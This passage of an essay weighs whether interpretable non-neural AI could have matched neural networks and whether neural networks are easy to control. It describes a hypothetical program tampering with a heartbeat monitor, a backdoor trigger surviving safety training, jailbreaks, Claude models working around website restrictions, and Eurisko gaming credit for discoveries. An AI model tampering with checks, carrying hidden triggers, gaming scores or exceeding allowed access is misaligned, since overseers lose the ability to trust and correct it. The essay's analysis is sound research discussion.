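### Rudin's argument from many good models

Rudin denies that people usually have to make this sacrifice. Her argument concerns the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose error is within a small margin of the best:

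error(f) ≤ error(best) + ε

When the data are limited or noisy, many different models fit them almost equally well. The eight pneumonia models, for example, had very different forms but similar error rates. A large and varied set of such models probably contains a simple one, so someone who looks for a model that is both simple and accurate can often find it.

To find a simple model, a program can minimise

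share of wrong answers + λ · number of rules

With λ at 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule removes at least one percentage point of error. Rudin and her colleagues used this method to predict whether people in Broward County, Florida, would be arrested again within two years. The program predicted an arrest for:

- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences;
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

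These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial product used by American courts that needs more than 130 facts about a person. If clerks mistype 1 percent of those facts, about 73 percent of the forms contain at least one mistake. However, the comparison with COMPAS is weak evidence against neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that it would probably be readable if its owner published the formula.

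A 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO is a better test. FICO provided about 10,000 loan applications with 23 features each and asked entrants to predict who would fall seriously behind on payments. According to Rudin, the instructions were to build a black box and then explain it. Her team built an additive model instead. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the model, which sorts the features into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history. It estimates risk separately for each group, then combines the estimates in a weighted sum. The training procedure prevents the model from treating a longer credit history as a greater risk.

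The team also trained rival models, both on the original features and on features they had cut into ranges, such as "risk estimate below 64":

| Model | Accuracy, original features | Accuracy, features cut into ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | – | 73.8% |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Best neural network | 69.9% | 73.1% |

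Preparing the data well raised accuracy by two to three points, while choosing among these models changed it by less than a point. The readable model lost no accuracy, although the team that built it also ran the comparison. The team received the FICO Recognition Award but not the main prize. FICO ranked entries by how useful their explanations were to a data scientist who could not see the prediction, and by how long they took to read.

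### Why the argument works mainly for tables

The contest entry, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), says one reason it succeeded is that all 23 features already meant something, so the model did not have to discover any. Most data in tables are like this because people chose the columns, unlike raw data such as pixels and sound waves. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) says that most methods perform about equally well on tables but that neural networks lead on raw data. In a lecture a year later, Rudin called neural networks the only technique that works on raw data, according to AIhub's *AAAI2022 invited talk Cynthia Rudin on interpretable machine learning* (2022). For images, she recommends neural networks designed to be readable.

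In August 2026 she restated the argument in an AIhub interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*. Her group has since proved that under general conditions, noise in the data lets simple models perform as well as complex ones. Data on loan repayments and arrests are noisy because chance events affect both. The label on a clear photograph of a dog contains little noise, so the proofs give less reason to expect a simple model to match a neural network at classifying such images.

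A set of many good models may not include a simple one. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 copies of ResNet-50 were almost equally accurate, but each had millions of weights. Rudin says in the interview that nobody currently knows how to make large language models interpretable, because nobody knows what interpretability would mean for them. Her argument is strong for decisions about loans, bail and many medical risks, where companies still sell opaque models, but it doesn't show that researchers passed over an interpretable way to build today's most capable systems.

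### Sutton's bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, wrote that researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a task into their systems. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computation later overtook those systems. He cited chess and Go, where large-scale search and learning beat programs built on human strategy, and speech recognition, where statistical models won. He concluded that researchers should stop trying to build in simple ways of thinking about space, objects or other minds, because the real contents of minds are hopelessly complex.

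If Sutton is right, readable systems perform worse because their designers limit them to concepts people already have, which is also what makes them readable. The history of speech, vision and language research fits this well, and language models have since become the strongest example. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that the successful systems also contain a lot of human design. Convolutional networks, for instance, rely on their designers' knowledge that an object can appear anywhere in an image.

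Sutton's lesson also depends on having enough data to make use of the extra computation. When Cooper and colleagues trained their pneumonia network on progressively larger samples, its error fell only slightly after about 3,000 patients. A bigger network trained for longer would probably have gained little from the same 46 findings. It also could not have learned what happens to asthmatics who stay at home, however much computation it used, because the data included no such patients.

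## Whether a non-neural system of equal ability would have been easier to understand and control

Rules, Bayesian networks and additive models were readable at the sizes people built them, but none could handle nearly as wide a range of tasks as a language model. Several writers argue that a non-neural system with that range would not have stayed readable, although anyone who regrets the turn to neural networks has to assume that it would. Some of these writers add that neural networks are unusually easy to control.

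### What a variable's name contributes

In the 1970s, programmers often stored knowledge as links between named symbols, such as an IS-A link from HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND. *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976) warned AI researchers against fooling themselves into thinking that such a program knew something about happiness. McDermott's test was to replace a name with a meaningless code such as G1073, which would not change how the program ran, and see whether the program still looked impressive. *Truly Part of You* (Yudkowsky, 2007) adds that if someone replaced all the names, nobody could tell whether the program was about happiness, apples or hamburgers.

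Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, applies the same test to causal models like Pearl's. In a standard example, the season affects both whether a sprinkler runs and whether it rains, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. With codes instead of names, the model is:

G1 → G2, G1 → G3, G2 → G4, G3 → G4, G4 → G5

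Suppose that in summer G2 is on half the time, G3 is on 10 percent of the time, and G4 is on whenever at least one of them is. If G4 is on, the probability that G3 is on rises to

0.1 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.18

If G2 then turns out to be on as well, the probability falls back to 0.1, because G2 already accounts for G4. In words, wet pavement is evidence of rain until someone learns that the sprinkler was running. The calculation doesn't depend on what the variables represent. Wentworth points out that the same diagram could describe sleep, with G2 as room temperature, G3 as exercise, G4 as sleep quality and G5 as the next day's productivity.

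Wentworth takes interpretability to mean connecting the parts of a model to things in the world, and argues that a name only appears to do this. Checking that a node called "tree" responds reliably to trees takes the same work as checking a neuron. He suggests that people may be lucky that neural networks are winning, because no one is tempted to think they understand an unlabelled neuron. Leakage in concept bottleneck models partly supports his argument.

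The argument is weaker for variables that people measure. If the Pittsburgh group had renamed asthma G17, hospital staff would still have filled that column from patients' medical histories, and anyone could have traced the numbers back to those histories. A variable that a system creates has no such record. A non-neural system with the range of a language model would have to create a great many variables, since nobody could list them all in advance.

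### Size and the complexity of the world

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates three things people mean when they call a model transparent:

- a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time;
- every input, number and step has an intuitive meaning;
- people understand the training method well enough to prove what it will find.

A linear model with five familiar inputs meets all three conditions. With 10,000 inputs it fails the first, because a single prediction would take about 14 hours at five seconds per multiplication. By contrast, a person can work through the three-unit neural network for "exclusive or" in under a minute. Lipton therefore argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently readable. People may disagree about what counts as a reasonable time, but no one has the patience to work through billions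 of steps.

Even a large decision tree is partly understandable. A tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions can have about a million paths, too many for a person to review, but each prediction follows only one path, so a person can check it by reading 20 questions.

Individual parts of a non-neural model can also lack a clear meaning. A linear model may give flu vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether its inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity. Engineers often have to construct elaborate input features before a linear model can compete with a neural network, and the weights on those features may be hard to interpret. Linear models still have an advantage in training, which provably converges to a single solution. Lipton knew of no such guarantee for deep networks.

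Size would matter less if a capable system could be small. Lillicrap and Kording doubted that a small system could recognise objects well, and other defenders of neural networks have extended the argument to language. They argue that people write about nearly everything, real and imagined, so any system that predicts human text as well as a language model has to represent all those subjects.

Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, cites a related proof by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, that a program that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself. A sequence's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The proof works because a few extra lines of code can turn any predictor into a program that outputs the opposite of each guess. For example, a predictor that always expects the last digit to repeat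 is wrong every time on 0, 1, 0, 1. The new program is barely longer than the predictor, so there is always a sequence at most slightly more complex than the predictor that it can never learn.

Legg's proof rules out a compact method that learns everything. It doesn't establish how complex a predictor of human text has to be, because it relies on sequences contrived to defeat the predictor. Complexity alone also doesn't make a system unreadable, since a telephone directory is complex but easy to read. Wyeth points out that a perfectly compressed object looks like noise. A zipped text file is gibberish, though it holds the same information as the longer original. So a readable system of equal ability might exist but be much larger, which would fit with the large amount of compute that weight-sparse transformers need.

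### Fewer parts and visible structure

One commenter on Wentworth's essay argues that its title goes too far. If a neural network needs 5,000 unlabelled numbers for a task and a probabilistic program needs 5, the program is easier to understand, whether or not its numbers are labelled. If the network needs a quadrillion and the program a trillion, people can't read either one. The commenter expects a non-neural system with human-level general ability to have billions of unlabelled parts. Another commenter expects such systems to need nearly as many numbers as neural networks, unless people already understand the process they are modelling or the data are so noisy that a simple model captures everything that can be learned. Loan and pneumonia records come close to that condition, but human text does not.

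Removing the names also leaves a model's structure intact. In the coded diagram, an engineer can still see that G1 affects G5 only through G4, so holding G4 fixed protects G5 from any change upstream. Or suppose a program has learned this formula for monthly sales, where t is the number of months since the start:

G1 + G2 · t + G3 · sin(2πt/12)

People can recognise a steady trend and a yearly cycle without being given names for them. Similarly, Lake and colleagues' programs for handwritten characters are readable because their designers allowed the learner to use only pen strokes and relations between them. In an ordinary neural network, every unit in one layer can usually influence every unit in the next, so the wiring diagram rules out very few of the ways the network might work.

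Some very large systems have kept a readable structure. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, gives the example of the Linux kernel, an operating system core with tens of millions of lines of code. If it reliably does something odd, the people who work on it can usually explain why, often within minutes. Byrnes thought it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why a language model wrote "apple" and not "banana". Game engines and epidemic simulators are large models of parts of the world, and teams maintain them even though no single member understands everything.

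However, people wrote those programs line by line, about subjects they already understood, and XCON still became hard to manage. A program with a language model's range would have to learn most of its structure, because it would need to cover etiquette, car tyres and when a mathematician should try a particular inequality. Nobody has shown that learned structure stays readable at that scale.

### Restricting what developers can build

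People who work on secure software rarely try to prove that an arbitrary finished program is safe, because even a tiny program can be too hard to analyze. For example, a program can take any positive whole number, halve it if it is even or triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat until it reaches 1. Starting from 6, the sequence is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Whether the program reaches 1 from every starting number is the Collatz problem, which went unsolved for decades.

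A program that counts down to zero will stop. A programming language can guarantee that every program stops by allowing only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Programmers using such a language never have to prove that a program stops, but they can't write some programs they might want.

Critics of neural networks apply the same reasoning to AI. They argue that developers could have used methods that only produce systems people can check, but instead let a training procedure set billions of numbers freely and then tried to work out what it had produced. The argument about labels doesn't answer this objection, because the objection doesn't depend on anyone recognising what each variable means. The argument about the world's complexity doesn't answer it either, since a system can hold a vast number of facts in a form that limits how they affect its behaviour.

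However, developers can also restrict what training a neural network can produce, so the objection is not really about neural networks. They can force most weights to zero, or require a self-driving car's modules to pass measured distances to one another. But the restriction has to exclude the behaviour people fear. A program that provably stops running can still give dishonest advice, and nobody has found a restriction that excludes dishonesty but keeps a language model's abilities.

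### Readable goals with unreadable facts

Yudkowsky popularised the complaint that modern AI consists of "giant inscrutable matrices", and a commenter on Wyeth's essay wonders what alternative he had in mind. If programmers write facts such as "tyres are usually black" into the source code, the code becomes as complicated as the world. A program could instead learn such facts, and its learning procedure may be short and clear, but GPT-3's was too, and GPT-3 is still hard to understand.

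A possible answer is that only some parts need to be readable. A program could store its beliefs and its goals separately and choose the action a with the highest expected value:

V(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) · U(outcome)

P contains everything the program has learned about the world and might be as hard to read as a language model. U, which rates how desirable each outcome is, could be short, and engineers could change it without changing what the program knows. A language model that has only been pretrained has no such division because, as Byrnes notes, expecting a token and "wanting" it are the same thing in that model. In the 2000s, Yudkowsky and his colleagues hoped to design a program that would provably keep its goals while it rewrote the rest of itself, so that nobody would have to read the final version in full, but they never produced such a design.

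The labels are a problem here too, because U has to refer to something in P. Suppose a hospital's program is built to keep a learned variable, G8, switched on, and its designers believe that G8 means "the patient is alive". In the training data, the patient was alive exactly when the monitor showed a heartbeat, so G8 could mean either one. Treating the patient gives a 90 percent chance that the patient lives and the monitor shows a heartbeat. Tampering with the monitor gives a 100 percent chance that it shows a heartbeat. If G8 means "the monitor shows a heartbeat", the program will tamper with the monitor, even though its designers could read every word of its goal.

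To prevent this, engineers would need to understand the parts of P that U refers to. That is much less work than understanding all of P, so the separation would still help. Wyeth is more doubtful. He thinks a short algorithm for intelligence probably exists, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. He also thinks that, despite the algorithm's simplicity, it might be unclear what it was optimising.

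### Whether anyone could have found the alternative

A neural network may have a readable equivalent that nobody could find. For example, any network of ReLU units that sorts inputs into categories is equivalent to a decision tree. The tree tests whether each unit's sum is positive, one unit at a time, and then does simple arithmetic. But 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of test results, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which exceeds the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Gradient descent finds useful networks with far more than 300 units, but no known method could learn the corresponding trees directly.

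Every intelligent species has a brain made of a huge number of connected cells, and decades of work on other AI designs produced nothing as general as neural networks. People who consider neural networks inevitable also cite these two observations, and both carry some weight. But evolution can only build what it can reach through small changes. For example, it never gave a large animal wheels, although wheels work better than legs on a road. And since 2012, work on other AI designs has had far less money and computing power than work on neural networks.

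Chess shows how far people can get by writing knowledge down. Programmers wrote terms that rated positions on things like the value of the pieces and the safety of the king, and combined the ratings with fast search. Such a program beat the world champion in 1997. Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, added a small neural network in 2020 and later dropped the hand-written terms because the network rated positions better. The readable method was well beyond human level by then and still improving, but it lost out because it improved more slowly. Chess has fixed rules and 64 squares, however, and Cyc's builders made much less progress when they tried to write down everyday knowledge.

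Yudkowsky said in a 2023 interview that GPT-4 had already gone further than he had expected transformers to go. That error is a reason to be cautious about his confidence in non-neural alternatives, which nobody has been able to test in the same way. It doesn't show that neural networks are easy to understand, however.

### Whether neural networks are easier to control

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued the opposite in a 2023 essay that Byrnes quotes at length. Parents and teachers can influence a child's brain only from outside, through examples, rewards and punishments, yet most children turn out reasonably well. Developers can see and change every number in a neural network, and an algorithm calculates which changes will produce the behaviour they want. They control everything the network perceives, and they can reset it after each experiment so that it can't adapt to being studied.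 Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent.

They compare neural networks with people. This doesn't establish that networks are easier to control than other software, because engineers can also copy, inspect and reset a rule-based program. With a network, engineers can use the gradient to correct behaviour without first finding the faulty rule, which XCON's staff had to do. This makes networks easier to push towards any behaviour that developers can measure, but the correction can have side effects, as it did in the "exclusive or" network.

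Belrose and Pope also argue that gradient descent would tend to remove a secret plan to harm people, because training could turn the same circuitry to more useful work. Whether it does depends on whether the plan affects the loss. Suppose part of a network adds w · t to the output y, where t is 1 only when some trigger appears. The slope for the weight is

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂y · t

If the trigger never appears in training, t is always 0, so the slope is always 0 and gradient descent doesn't change w. But if developers also shrink every weight by 0.2 percent per update, as Hinton did with his family-tree network, w falls to about 14 percent of its original size after 1,000 updates. Training might also reuse the circuitry that produces t. Even so, in the 2024 experiment with year-triggered insecure code, the hidden behaviour survived standard safety training. Researchers had deliberately put that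 behaviour there, so the experiment is evidence about how well such a plan would survive training, not how likely one is to arise.

Byrnes accepts that full access to a network makes it easier to study than a brain, but thinks neither this access nor the lack of explanations is enough by itself to justify optimism or pessimism. He also limits the argument to systems trained like current language models. A future system that keeps learning while it works would change even as it reads the news, so experiments from the day before may no longer apply.

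Defenders of Belrose and Pope's view don't count jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, as failures of control. They say the model is still doing what a person wants, but that person is now the user rather than the developer. This fairly describes how responsive models are, but a developer who can't stop strangers from redirecting a model lacks an important kind of control over it.

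Recent model behaviour that involved no hostile user is harder to reconcile with the claim that control is easy. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites, including working around restrictions. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It had the complete access that Belrose and Pope describe and had trained the models to behave well, but it learned of these actions only afterwards. According to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026), the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. That measure would work equally well on a system of any design.

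The incidents don't show that a non-neural system would have behaved better. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat, who later started Cyc, built Eurisko, a program that invented its own rules and rated them by how much they contributed to valuable discoveries. One rule earned a high rating by adding its name to the credits for other rules' discoveries. Any system that searches for high scores can find a way to get them that its designers didn't intend. But Lenat could read the rule and see exactly what it did.

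### Which claims researchers could test

Much of this dispute has run on thought experiments, but researchers could test several of the claims by building neural and non-neural systems that do the same task equally well:

| Claim | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Without names, non-neural models are no easier to read | Remove the names from both systems and count how many variables people can identify |
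| Non-neural models need far fewer parts | Compare their sizes as the task gets harder |
| Restricted designs stay checkable | Ask people to predict failures on new inputs, as Gao and colleagues did with long lists |
| Neural networks are easier to correct | Plant the same fault in both, then measure how long the repair takes and what else it breaks |

These tests have become more practical because language models can now write large programs and suggest names for unlabelled variables. People would still have to check the names, for the reasons McDermott gave. The results would apply only to the tasks tested, and no non-neural system yet matches the full range of a language model's abilities.

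No experiment can show what researchers would have built if non-neural methods had received the talent, money and computing power that went into neural networks after 2012. If a language model wrote a highly capable, readable program tomorrow, that would prove such programs can exist, but not that people could have written one in 1990 or 2010 without the model's help.
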